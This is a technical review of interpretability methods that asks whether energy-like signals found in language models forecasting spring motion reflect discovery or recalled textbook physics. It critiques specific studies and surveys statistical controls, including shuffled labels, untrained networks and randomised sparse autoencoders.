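# Physics inside AI models: telling discovery from memorised textbook knowledge

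## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Nobody writes the finished program line by line, so working out what happens inside it has become a research field. Some researchers in this field give a network data about moving bodies, record the numbers it computes, and look for ones that vary with energy, momentum or some other quantity from a physics course. Finding such numbers may not mean that the network has discovered physics.

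Discovery is hard to establish in language models because their training text already includes physics. Suppose a researcher gives a model the positions, taken at regular intervals, of a mass moving back and forth on a spring, and asks for the next few. The model continues the list well, and one of its internal signals tracks the energy of the spring. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result for a row of three masses. The model may have derived the concept of energy from the numbers it was given, or it may have learned it from text about springs during training.

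Models now produce results found in no training text. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic found a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. The question is therefore what a given internal signal shows, not whether AI can go beyond recall.

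### Inside a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which can be a word, part of a word or, in many recent models, a single digit. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model acquires its general knowledge and stores it in its weights.

In-context learning means getting better at a task from material in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a model is learning in context if it predicts a spring's motion more accurately after seeing several hundred positions than after seeing thirty.

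Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every token, while the weights stay fixed from one prompt to the next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Researchers studying transformer activations focus mostly on the residual stream, which is a vector of activations at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a layer first adds the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and then adds the output of a small network that transforms the information at the position itself. Because layers only add to the stream, a quantity written by an early layer can persist for many layers, whether or not any later layer uses it.

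A probe is a simple model, usually linear, fitted to read a chosen quantity out of a network's activations. To read energy, for example, the researcher fits w and b so that w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, is as close as possible to the true energy. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that keeping the probe simple avoids trivial successes. A flexible enough probe could calculate the energy from the positions itself, and its score would then reflect the probe's abilities rather than the network's. A cruder method skips the fitting and checks whether any single activation correlates with the quantity.

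Probes find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that finds features first, rewriting activations as a combination of a few active features out of many. The researcher then tries to label those features. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. SAE features are still only candidates, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for validating both a feature's label and its causal effect. Different SAEs can also split the same activations in different ways.

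An intervention tests for causation by changing a model's activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers may remove a component's contribution (ablation), replace activations with those from a different input (patching) or shift activations along a chosen direction (steering).

### Where the knowledge came from, and whether the network uses it

"The model discovered energy" combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first, about provenance, is that the idea of energy came from the data in the prompt and not from the training text. The second, about use, is that the network uses that idea to compute its forecast.

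A successful probe shows that information is available in a network, but not whether anything downstream uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on neuroscience, which ran into the same difficulty earlier. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Networks can likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task never required.

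In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a study of in-context learning, probes reached 100% accuracy, but interventions at any single position in the prompt transferred the task to a new prompt 0% of the time. The task did transfer when the intervention covered nearly all the example positions together, so the network was using the information, but in a form spread across those positions. An intervention may therefore fail only because it targeted the wrong place, even though the network uses the information.

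Suppose a researcher raises the energy signal and the network forecasts a wider swing, by exactly the amount that mechanics predicts. This would be strong evidence of use but no evidence about provenance, since a student who learned energy conservation from a textbook also calculates with it. Better interventions would not reveal provenance either, because they examine only the finished network, and provenance depends on how it was trained.

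It is hard to establish what a model's training data contained. Contamination means that the data included the answer, law or problem that a test asks the model to work out, and it can occur despite careful precautions. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can re-derive published findings from the original data, and it keeps the published conclusions out of the system's workspace. It claims only that this protocol is blind, and it cannot prove that the underlying model was not pretrained on related papers. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that rediscovering a known law may show that a system is competent but does not establish scientific creativity, because the law may have been in the training data.

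A discovery can be new to the network or new to science. Physicists already know that energy is conserved, but if a network with no access to physics texts arrived at that law, it would be new to the network, and that would still be interesting. Looking inside a model cannot by itself establish a law that is new to science. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world that other evidence has to test, since the network may compute its answers in a way that has no counterpart in nature.

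### Recall, recognition and inference

Provenance comes in degrees, and three grades are enough for most of the evidence.

Recall means producing a law or fact stored in the model's weights during training. For example, a model prompted for the energy of a mass on a spring outputs the textbook formula without needing any data.

Recognition is using data in the prompt to identify a law the model learned in training, and to fit its constants. For example, if a list of a spring's positions rises and falls like a sine wave, the model only has to find that wave's height, frequency and starting point. The form of the law is already known, but the result can look like discovery because the constants are new. There may be no text anywhere about a spring with exactly that frequency.

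In-context inference means using data in the prompt to work out a structure that the training data did not supply. If the force on the mass followed a rule that nobody had written about, and the model's forecasts came to follow that rule, the model must have worked it out from the numbers in the prompt.

In-context learning covers both recognition and in-context inference. A forecast that improves as the prompt grows does little to show which one the model is using, because more data helps it both to discover an unknown law and to estimate the constants of a known one.

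The nearest published precedent is *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), which separates task recognition from task learning. In its example, a model that sees film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" can recognise the task from the kinds of text involved, and it often does well even when the labels are wrong. Task learning means picking up a new mapping, for which correct pairs are crucial. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities through pretraining and found that they compete. The distinction fits physics imperfectly, because a model that merely recognises a spring still needs correct numbers to fit its constants. Scrambling the data would ruin that model's forecast too, so a ruined forecast would not show that the model had been inferring a law.

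The distinction between recognition and inference is also unclear in some cases. A force that grows as the 1.7th power of the distance could be considered a new law, or a member of the familiar family of power laws with an odd constant. The answer depends on what the model had already learned, and so on what was in the training text.

Recall includes more than verbatim memorisation. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes a standard test for verbatim memorisation, in which researchers split a training passage in two, give the model the first part, and check whether it reproduces the second exactly. But the paper also notes that models very often learn a fact without memorising any document that states it. A law of physics is an extreme case because it appears in thousands of wordings and many solved problems, so a model could have learned mechanics even if it couldn't complete a single sentence from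 any mechanics textbook.

This matters because a model may have learned a law from its training data even if the simulated trajectory it is tested on was freshly generated. The model has probably not memorised that trajectory, but this does not show that it discovered the law. Verbatim memory of a text and general knowledge of a law both defeat a claim of discovery, and a search of the training data for the exact numbers can detect only the first. *SoK: Memorization in General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2023) acknowledges that there is no agreed point at which memorising ends and generalising begins, and adopts a working definition of memorisation as learning with only little generalisation. Claims of discovery can be judged without an exact boundary, because a model that generalised a great deal to extract mechanics from its training texts still learned mechanics from those texts.

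### One spring, worked through

The claim "this signal tracks energy" can mean less than it seems to, even before we ask about provenance. A mass on a spring shows how. If a unit mass on a spring of unit stiffness is pulled out to a distance A and released, its position is x = A cos t and its velocity is v = −A sin t. Kinetic energy, the energy of motion, is v²/2. Potential energy, stored in the stretched or squeezed spring, is x²/2. Their sum is the total energy, and kinetic minus potential is the Lagrangian, a quantity used in advanced mechanics to derive the equations of motion.

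Squaring a cosine gives a wave of twice the frequency, so nearly everything here is the same curve, cos 2t, shifted, stretched or turned upside down. The last column gives the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relation.

| Quantity | Value over time | Correlation with cos 2t |
|---|---|---|
| Position, x | A cos t | 0 over a full cycle |
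| Position squared, x² | (A²/2)(1 + cos 2t) | 1 |
| Potential energy | (A²/4)(1 + cos 2t) | 1 |
| Kinetic energy | (A²/4)(1 − cos 2t) | −1 |
| Lagrangian | −(A²/2) cos 2t | −1 |
| Total energy | A²/2 | undefined, as it never changes |

An activation that follows cos 2t therefore correlates perfectly, up to sign, with kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian, so the three correlations count as one finding. Potential energy is half of x², so an activation that seems to track energy may only track a squared coordinate, which a model can compute without using any physics.

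The network may not even need to square anything. The distance from the rest position, which is x without its minus sign, correlates with potential energy at about 0.98 over a full cycle. When the positions are given as text, centred on zero, this distance is just the digits without the minus sign.

Physicists care most about total energy because it is conserved, but a quantity that stays constant within a single run can't be correlated with anything in that run. Total energy varies only when the analyst pools runs that started from different distances. Pooling brings back the earlier problem in a weaker form, because a wider swing has both a larger total energy and larger values of x². If the total energies are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the analyst samples all parts of the cycle equally, x² correlates with total energy at 1/√3, or about 0.58. A signal that encodes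 only x² would reach that figure, even though x² is not conserved. Comparing the signal with random numbers would not expose the problem, because random numbers would score near zero, so the analyst needs to compare it with x² itself.

Forecasting the spring does not require energy either. For readings a fixed interval h apart, the next position is 2 cos h times the current position, minus the previous position. This rule is exact for this spring at any starting distance. A model can fit its only constant, 2 cos h, from three successive readings if the middle one is not zero. A network that used this rule would make perfect forecasts without using energy, even if a probe could read energy from its activations.

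## Energy signals in language models that forecast motion

A network can forecast a spring's motion without using energy, so a language model that forecasts springs need not contain an energy signal. The most direct claim that one does comes from *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2025). The August 2025 version reported internal features that correlate with energy and concluded that LLMs encode meaningful physical concepts during in-context learning. The researchers revised the paper so heavily in 2026 that the two versions amount to separate experiments.

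| | August 2025 version | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3, probably the 32B size | Qwen3-14B, with other models for comparison |
| Main systems | Three masses on springs; three linked pendulums | Three masses on springs |
| Prompt | One coordinate's numbers, no instructions | A description of the task, then all three positions at every step |
| Longest history | 1,024 steps | 512 steps |
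| Where the authors looked | SAE features | Raw residual-stream activations |
| Test of use | Deleting features | Gradient attribution |

### The first version

The 2025 experiments simulated two systems. One was three masses joined in a line by two springs, and the other was three pendulums hanging side by side with springs between neighbours. Each trajectory had randomly chosen masses, spring stiffnesses, natural spring lengths and starting conditions.

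They then turned each coordinate into its own list of numbers. They rescaled the numbers to a standard size, kept three decimal digits and dropped the decimal point, so that 0.582 became 582. They gave Qwen3, a family of language models with downloadable weights, only this list, with no instructions or mention of springs, and it continued the list for 32 steps. They report results for layers numbered up to 63. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 64 layers for the 32-billion-parameter model and 40 for the 14-billion one, so the first version probably used the larger model.

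Song and colleagues trained 85 SAEs on the model's residual stream, with separate ones for different layers and history lengths. Each SAE had 10,240 features for a vector of 5,120 activations. For each feature, they computed the absolute Pearson correlation with total energy, kinetic energy, potential energy and a random baseline.

The correlations with energy exceeded the random baseline in every layer. They were weak in the earliest layers, rose steeply towards the middle of the network and then levelled off or fell slightly. Longer histories gave stronger correlations.

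A feature could match total energy by numerical coincidence, so the authors added a second check. Among the 1% of features most correlated with total energy, they tested whether those with higher correlations also correlated more strongly with kinetic and potential energy. This pattern held for the springs even with short histories, but for the pendulums it held for kinetic energy only with longer histories. The authors took this as a sign that the features genuinely represent energy.

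This check is easy to pass. In a vibrating spring system, kinetic and potential energy have equal averages over time, so a trajectory with more of one usually has more of the other, and of their sum. Any feature that tracks how vigorously the masses are moving would do well on it. In the pendulum system, potential energy is on a much larger scale than kinetic energy, so total energy is almost the same as potential energy. This explains the weak link with kinetic energy at short histories, but not the rise at longer ones, which is the more interesting part of the result.

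The rescaling causes a more basic problem by removing the size of the swing from the model's input. If every mass in a spring system swings twice as far around the same rest position, the energy of the vibration quadruples, but the model receives the same rescaled lists, because the formula in the paper's appendix subtracts an offset and divides by a spread that both adjust to the size of the swing. Each list also covers only one of the three masses. The features therefore cannot track the total energy that the simulator computed.

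The feature may represent something that correlates with energy across the sampled trajectories. A stiffer spring oscillates faster and stores more energy at a given stretch. Because the stiffness varied at random, a feature that responds only to frequency could correlate with total energy.

### What "no explicit prior exposure" can mean

In the first version, Song and colleagues write that language models predict these trajectories "despite having no explicit prior exposure". This is hard to accept at face value. Qwen Team pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, including books and STEM material. The team extracted trillions of tokens from PDF-like documents and used earlier models to write trillions more, including textbooks. A second stage of pretraining, on about 5 trillion tokens, raised the share of science, coding and reasoning data. Springs and pendulums are among the first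 systems taught in any mechanics course, so it would be remarkable if this corpus left them out.

The phrase could be true in narrower senses, though none of them rules out recall. The simulated trajectories were new, and the authors did not train Qwen3 to forecast trajectories before testing it. Nor did anyone label its activations with energies and train it to match them. The revision's abstract is worded more carefully, and its phrase "without any physics-specific supervision" fits this last sense.

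### The deletion experiment

In the first version, the researchers tested whether the model uses its energy features by removing those most correlated with energy. They measured how much the error grew over the next 16 steps, for histories of 256, 512 and 1,024 steps. Forecasts for the springs got worse at all three lengths. For the pendulums, the damage was greater at the longer lengths. The researchers concluded that the model needs these features to forecast successfully.

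They do not report a control in which they removed random features unrelated to energy, matched in number and activity. Removing dozens of active features might spoil a forecast regardless of what those features track.

An experiment on a different task shows why such a control is useful. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, gave a small language model prompts that attach labels to sets of trigger words, and asked it for the right label for a new list of words. Deleting nine selected features cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. In 20 controls, they deleted nine other features with similar frequency and strength of activation, and accuracy averaged 93.6%. This suggests that the large drop was due to the particular features selected, rather than to the model failing whenever any nine similar features are deleted.

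The choice of baseline also matters, because an SAE never reproduces activations exactly, so feeding its output back into the model changes the forecast even when no features are deleted. Hoang and colleagues deal with this in one experiment by adding the SAE's error back in, and in another by comparing the forecast after deletion with the forecast from the SAE's full reconstruction. Song and colleagues describe a comparison with the original forecast, so some of the added error may come from the SAE rather than from the loss of energy features.

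Their SAEs reached a low training loss, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that accurate reconstruction of one dominant component can hide substantial error in everything else. In the revision, Song and colleagues give reconstruction error as a reason for working mainly with raw activations, since even small disturbances can change the model's numerical outputs.

The pendulum result may partly reflect how damage was measured, which was by dividing the added error by the original error. The original error tends to shrink as the history grows, so the measured damage can rise even if the model relies on energy no more than before. For example, if a deletion always adds 0.05 to the error, the relative increase is 50% when the original error is 0.10 and 100% when it is 0.05.

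### The revised forecasting task

The revision mostly concerns Qwen3-14B and three masses on springs. The prompt first describes the model as a "physics simulator" and names the mass-spring system. It then lists the positions of all three masses, time step by time step, with a vertical bar before each number.

This wording matters for working out where the energy signals come from, because Qwen3's training text will have linked the phrase "mass-spring system" to energy, sine waves and the equations of motion. The model therefore does not need to infer the kind of system from the numbers. The revision's discussion section still describes the input as free of external instructions, which was true only of the first version.

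The cue cannot be the whole explanation, because the first version reported similar correlations without it. Leaving out the cue does not rule out recall or recognition, though, since numbers that rise and fall like a sine wave are also a cue. Comparing the two versions is also a poor test of the wording's effect, because the model, the layout of the numbers and the method of analysis changed along with the prompt.

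At every future step, the authors insert the true positions of the first two masses and have the model generate only the third. This gives them a consistent place to record activations, namely the vertical bar just before the third number. It may also make the task much easier than it looks. In the first version's equations no spring ties the masses to a wall, so their total momentum never changes and their centre of mass moves at constant velocity. If the revision kept this arrangement, the third position follows directly from the other two:

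x₃ = a + bt − (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂)/m₃

Here m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the masses, t is time, and a and b are constants set by the starting conditions. A model that receives the true x₁ and x₂ could fit four constants (a, b and two mass ratios) to the history and then calculate x₃. It would not need energy or a description of how springs behave. Rescaling the positions changes the constants but not the form of the rule.

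The score combines the error in position with the error in the change from each step to the next, because a forecast that flattens out at the average position can get a moderate error on position alone. Each error is divided by the standard deviation of the true values, and the score is the square root of the sum of their squares. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a flat line at the average scores about 1 on each part, or about 1.41 overall. Both errors fell as the history grew from 32 to 512 steps. With short histories the model often produced only a rough oscillation, while with long ones it followed the timing and size of the swings.

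The internal analysis used 20 valid forecasts and, as a control group, 20 failed ones, all drawn from 500 trajectories. Most of the failed forecasts collapsed to a constant, which makes the control weaker. Once the model has output the same value for the third mass several times, those values are part of its input, and its later activations reflect a mass that has stopped moving. These activations would then correlate less with the true motion, whatever the model was computing before it failed. Failed forecasts that kept oscillating, but at the wrong frequency or amplitude, would make a better comparison.

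### Correlations in the raw activations

The revised paper searches the 5,120 dimensions of the residual stream directly. At every fourth layer and the last, it correlates each dimension with eight quantities: the Lagrangian, total energy, kinetic energy, potential energy, the third mass's position and velocity, and the squares of both. It pools the data over trajectories and time steps and looks at the 30 highest correlations in each of these layers.

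The results resemble those in the first version. Correlations with the Lagrangian are weak in the early layers, strengthen towards the middle layers, and then level off or fall slightly. Correlations with energy are stronger for longer histories and larger models, and they differ between model families.

The signal is weak in the early layers, as one would expect of any signal about the history. Activations are always recorded at the same character, the vertical bar, and the residual stream at that position initially contains only the bar itself. Attention has to bring in information about the numbers from other positions, which takes some layers. The rise towards the middle layers therefore shows where information about the trajectory has accumulated, and would probably look similar for many quantities other than energy. Model families differ in training text, architecture and width all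 at once, so a difference between two families does not identify its cause.

Including the squared position and velocity improves the comparison, because the one-spring example showed how easily a squared coordinate can be mistaken for energy. The comparison is still incomplete, because this system's potential energy depends on how far each spring is stretched, and so on the distances between neighbouring masses. The closest alternative to an energy signal would be the square of one of those stretches, and the third mass's position does not determine either stretch.

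### How large a correlation could chance produce?

Total energy is constant within a trajectory, which greatly affects the statistics. The figures below were calculated for this reference and do not come from either version of the paper.

Twenty trajectories with 32 forecast steps each give 640 pairs of an activation and an energy, but only 20 different energies. Suppose the 5,120 dimensions were independent noise, each constant within a trajectory. Each dimension would then have only 20 independent pairs. With 20 pairs, two unrelated quantities have a correlation stronger than 0.59 about 0.6% of the time, so about 30 of the 5,120 dimensions would pass that level by chance. A correlation stronger than 0.74 occurs about once in 5,000 tries, so the search would probably find one of those too.

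The result is very different if the target is a random number drawn afresh at all 640 time steps.

| Random target | Best of 5,120 dimensions | 30th best |
|---|---|---|
| One value per trajectory, with activations also constant in each | about 0.74 | about 0.59 |
| New value at each of 640 steps | about 0.15 | about 0.11 |

Song and colleagues compare total energy with a random target, which they describe as an arbitrary value drawn at the same scale as the energy. They do not say whether they drew one value for each trajectory or a new one at each step. If they drew one per trajectory, the target would have the same weakness as energy and the comparison would be fair. If they drew a new one at each step, total energy could beat the baseline several times over even if the model contained no energy signal.

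The upper row of the table is an extreme case, and real activations would give lower chance correlations. They change from step to step as the digits in the prompt change, and this variation cannot correlate with a quantity that stays constant within a trajectory. If half of each dimension's variance lay within trajectories, all the chance correlations would shrink by a factor of √0.5, from 0.74 to about 0.52 and from 0.59 to about 0.42.

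Real dimensions also correlate with one another, so searching 5,120 of them amounts to fewer independent tries. If they formed 100 equal groups whose members were perfectly correlated, the highest correlation arising by chance would be about 0.56. The 30th highest would be the same, since each group would have about 51 members. The right baseline for total energy therefore probably lies between the two rows of the table. Shuffling the energies among the 20 trajectories and repeating the search many times could locate it.

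Neuroscientists have had the same problem. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and paired them with an unrelated learning task. A standard analysis classified 42% of the neurons as encoding the value of an action, although its significance threshold implied that slightly less than 10% would be classified this way by chance. The analysis treated every trial as independent, but both the firing rates and the learned values changed slowly. One remedy, which *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* describes for one class of variables, is to compare the recordings with artificial sessions generated in the same way as the real ones. For the springs, this would mean using energies from newly simulated trajectories that never appeared in any prompt.

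Chance could also contribute to the two trends. Larger models usually have wider residual streams, which give the search more chances to find a high correlation by luck. Under the same extreme assumptions as before, the 30th best chance correlation would be about 0.49 in a network with 1,024 dimensions and 0.59 in one with 5,120. How chance would contribute to the effect of history is more speculative. After 512 steps, one more reading barely changes a summary of the series, such as its main frequency. Activations that carry such summaries may therefore be nearly constant within a trajectory when the history is long, which would raise chance correlations with total energy. Chance correlations with a random target redrawn at every step would not rise in this way.

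This objection does not apply to kinetic energy or the Lagrangian, because both vary within a trajectory. An activation must rise and fall at the right moments to correlate with them, so 20 trajectories provide many more than 20 chances for the correlation to fail, though fewer than 640 because neighbouring steps resemble each other. These correlations are therefore better evidence than the ones with total energy that the activations carry information about the motion. It is still unclear whether that information is energy or a squared coordinate.

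### Gradient attribution

The revised paper replaces deletion with gradient attribution. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one activation changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Computing gradients takes little computation because a single backward pass yields them for every activation. Gradient attribution also avoids the SAE's reconstruction error. Directions that correlated more strongly with energy also received more attribution for the predicted numbers, but there was no such pattern for displacement. The paper infers that the energy signal is more than numerical information copied from the input.

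This is better evidence of use than a correlation alone, but a gradient measures only the first-order effect of tiny changes around the activations' current values. If an output depends on an activation h as h², the gradient at h = 0 is zero, yet moving h to 2 changes the output by 4. A gradient can also overstate an effect, because the output may change steeply at first but level off after a very short distance, so that a change of realistic size has little effect. A ranking of attributions also doesn't test whether raising the signal would widen the forecast swing as mechanics predicts.

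It is also puzzling that displacement, unlike energy, shows no pattern. The activations come from the last character before the model outputs the third mass's position. By the end of that pass the network must have determined the first digit of that position, so activations that carry displacement should matter a lot. The lack of a pattern suggests that the method misses a good part of what the network uses. The network may spread displacement over many dimensions, or encode it digit by digit in a form that no single dimension tracks. Either way, the displacement result does little to strengthen the energy result. Squared displacement would be a better comparison, because it shares much of energy's variation but is not conserved.

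Changing the energy signal directly could provide stronger evidence. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict the next state of a pendulum, and a linear probe could read energy from its activations almost perfectly. When they replaced that signal with the value from a different state, the prediction barely changed. Song and colleagues have not reported this test on the energy signal in Qwen3.

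## Controls for chance, and tests of whether a signal is used

The correlations that Song and colleagues found in Qwen3 are hard to interpret without a null baseline, which is the score their method would get if the model contained no energy signal. Researchers usually obtain a null baseline by randomising either the labels or the network being searched.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the standard way to randomise labels. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A probe's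 selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes it easier for a probe to memorise labels.

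Selectivity depends on how researchers design the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, and the task may be too unlike language for a fair comparison.

Total energy stays constant within each spring trajectory, so a probe can memorise one value per trajectory. A control task would assign each trajectory one fixed random number. With 20 trajectories and 5,120 activations, a linear probe has more than enough weights to match any 20 numbers. If the analyst then tests the probe on other time steps from the same trajectories, it may score well on both the random numbers and the true energies by identifying the trajectory. Testing on new trajectories prevents this.

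Shuffling labels can also show whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes reported for the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

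In the spring experiments, the analyst could apply a similar control by shuffling energies only among trajectories with similar average values of the squared coordinate. A probe that reads only the squared coordinate would do about as well on the shuffled energies as on the true ones.

### Untrained networks

Random labels test the probe, but they do not show whether the network had to learn anything. A probe can read a great deal of information from an untrained network because the network transforms its input without destroying it.

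For example, suppose a wide untrained network receives a spring's position x. Many of its units output zero until their input passes a randomly set threshold, and then rise in a straight line. A weighted sum of these units is a curve made of short straight pieces, and with enough pieces it can follow x² closely. The spring's potential energy is proportional to x², and the linear probe supplies the weights, so the probe can read potential energy from the untrained network.

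Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, measured how wide a network needs to be for a linear probe to succeed even without training. They passed two hidden numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network, and tried to recover the numbers with a linear probe. With an untrained network, the probe's R² (the share of the target's variation that it accounts for) approached 1, a perfect score, at a width of about 100. Beyond that width, trained and untrained networks were indistinguishable by their probe scores.

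Running the regression backwards did distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Kutluozen and colleagues predicted the activations from the two hidden numbers and measured how much of the activations' variance this explained. At a width of 1,024, it explained about 0.2 of the variance in untrained networks, 0.78 in networks trained without a penalty on large weights, and 0.99 in networks trained with one. This test is less useful for language models, whose activations encode so much other information that energy would explain little of their variance even if the model relied on it.

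The problem also arises with real physical quantities. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) studied networks that receive the velocity field of a simulated two-dimensional fluid. It looked for directions in the activations that change little within a simulation but differ between simulations, as a conserved quantity should. In an untrained network, the best of these directions had a correlation of 0.948 with the fluid's energy, because energy is half the mean square of the input velocities and so is easy to compute from the input.

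*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested. For neural networks, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on the trained network and on B randomised copies of it. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + B), so with 100 copies it cannot be lower than about 0.01.

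The test considerably weakened some familiar results. Probes predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance at every layer of BERT, a widely studied language model, but no layer did significantly better than the 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

The third experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* probed a small language model, Pythia-160M, for the latitude and longitude of named places. The randomised copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. R² was already about 0.45 in the embeddings and fell to about 0.38 after the randomised layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, so training had added some geographic information to the layers, but much of the score came from the embeddings, which are also a product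 of training on text. Randomising only the layers therefore tests what the trained layers add. To test whether any training was necessary, a control must randomise the embeddings too.

Either version would be informative for Qwen3. In a newly initialised transformer, attention tends to spread almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so the activation at the vertical bar would be roughly an average over the digits so far. Because the mix of digits differs between trajectories, this average could correlate with energy to some degree even without training. Only running the same search on a randomised Qwen3 would show how strong the correlation is.

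A baseline that uses only the input helps test whether a probe is just reading information copied from that input. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) probes video generators, which turn noise into video over many steps. At the highest noise level, the input carries no useful information and the matched baseline performs at chance. Yet in two of the three generators, Wan and CogVideoX, physical quantities are most readable while the input is still very noisy, which a simple copy of the input cannot explain.

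### Sparse autoencoders with nothing to find

An SAE trains without labels, so its features might seem safer than probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding.

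To score the features automatically, they sampled 100 from each SAE and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe each one from text that activated it. The same model then used the description to judge which marked passages activated the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Trained and random models were easier to tell apart at the smallest sizes.

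The random models' features were interpretable because they were simple. Many responded to a single token, such as "small" or "tasks", so it was easy to write and check descriptions of them. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, and found that the spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. They claim that average interpretability scores fail to show that SAEs find anything extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

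Single-token features can also correlate with a physical quantity, even if the model has learned nothing about the physics. Suppose a spring's positions run from 000 to 999 over a full swing, and the model reads one digit at a time. A feature that is active only when the first digit is 9 has a correlation of about 0.54 with potential energy over a full cycle. If the feature is active when the first digit is 0 or 9, the correlation rises to about 0.88.

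Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They kept parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values and applied it to ordinary trained models. These partly random SAEs scored close to normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's output. One reason is that, with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

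In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features. The low training loss in Song and colleagues' first version is therefore weak evidence that their SAEs found the quantities Qwen3 computes with.

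### Which training made the difference?

A signal that appears in a trained network but not in untrained copies must be due to training. If the signal appears in both, it is less safe to conclude that training taught the network nothing. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studies a network that learns to build drug-like molecules. Probes could read every chemical property from an untrained copy almost as well as from the trained network, with a largest gap of 0.036. But only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had taught it something that these probes could not detect.

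Even a large gap between trained and untrained networks doesn't show which training data caused it. Modgil's experiment illustrates this by comparing several kinds of training on the same architecture. The main network learned to predict how the flow develops, using compressed representations instead of raw pixels. Another learned the same task on invented dynamics that conserve none of the fluid's usual quantities. A third was trained only on single frames, and learned to give matching representations to shifted, rotated and reflected copies of a frame. The table shows how well probes could read the flow's enstrophy (a measure of how strongly the fluid is swirling) and its number of vortices.

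| Training | R² for enstrophy | R² for vortex count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.531 |
| Prediction of real flow | 0.930 | 0.752 |
| Prediction of invented dynamics | 0.956 | 0.789 |
| Single frames, no motion | 0.973 | 0.842 |

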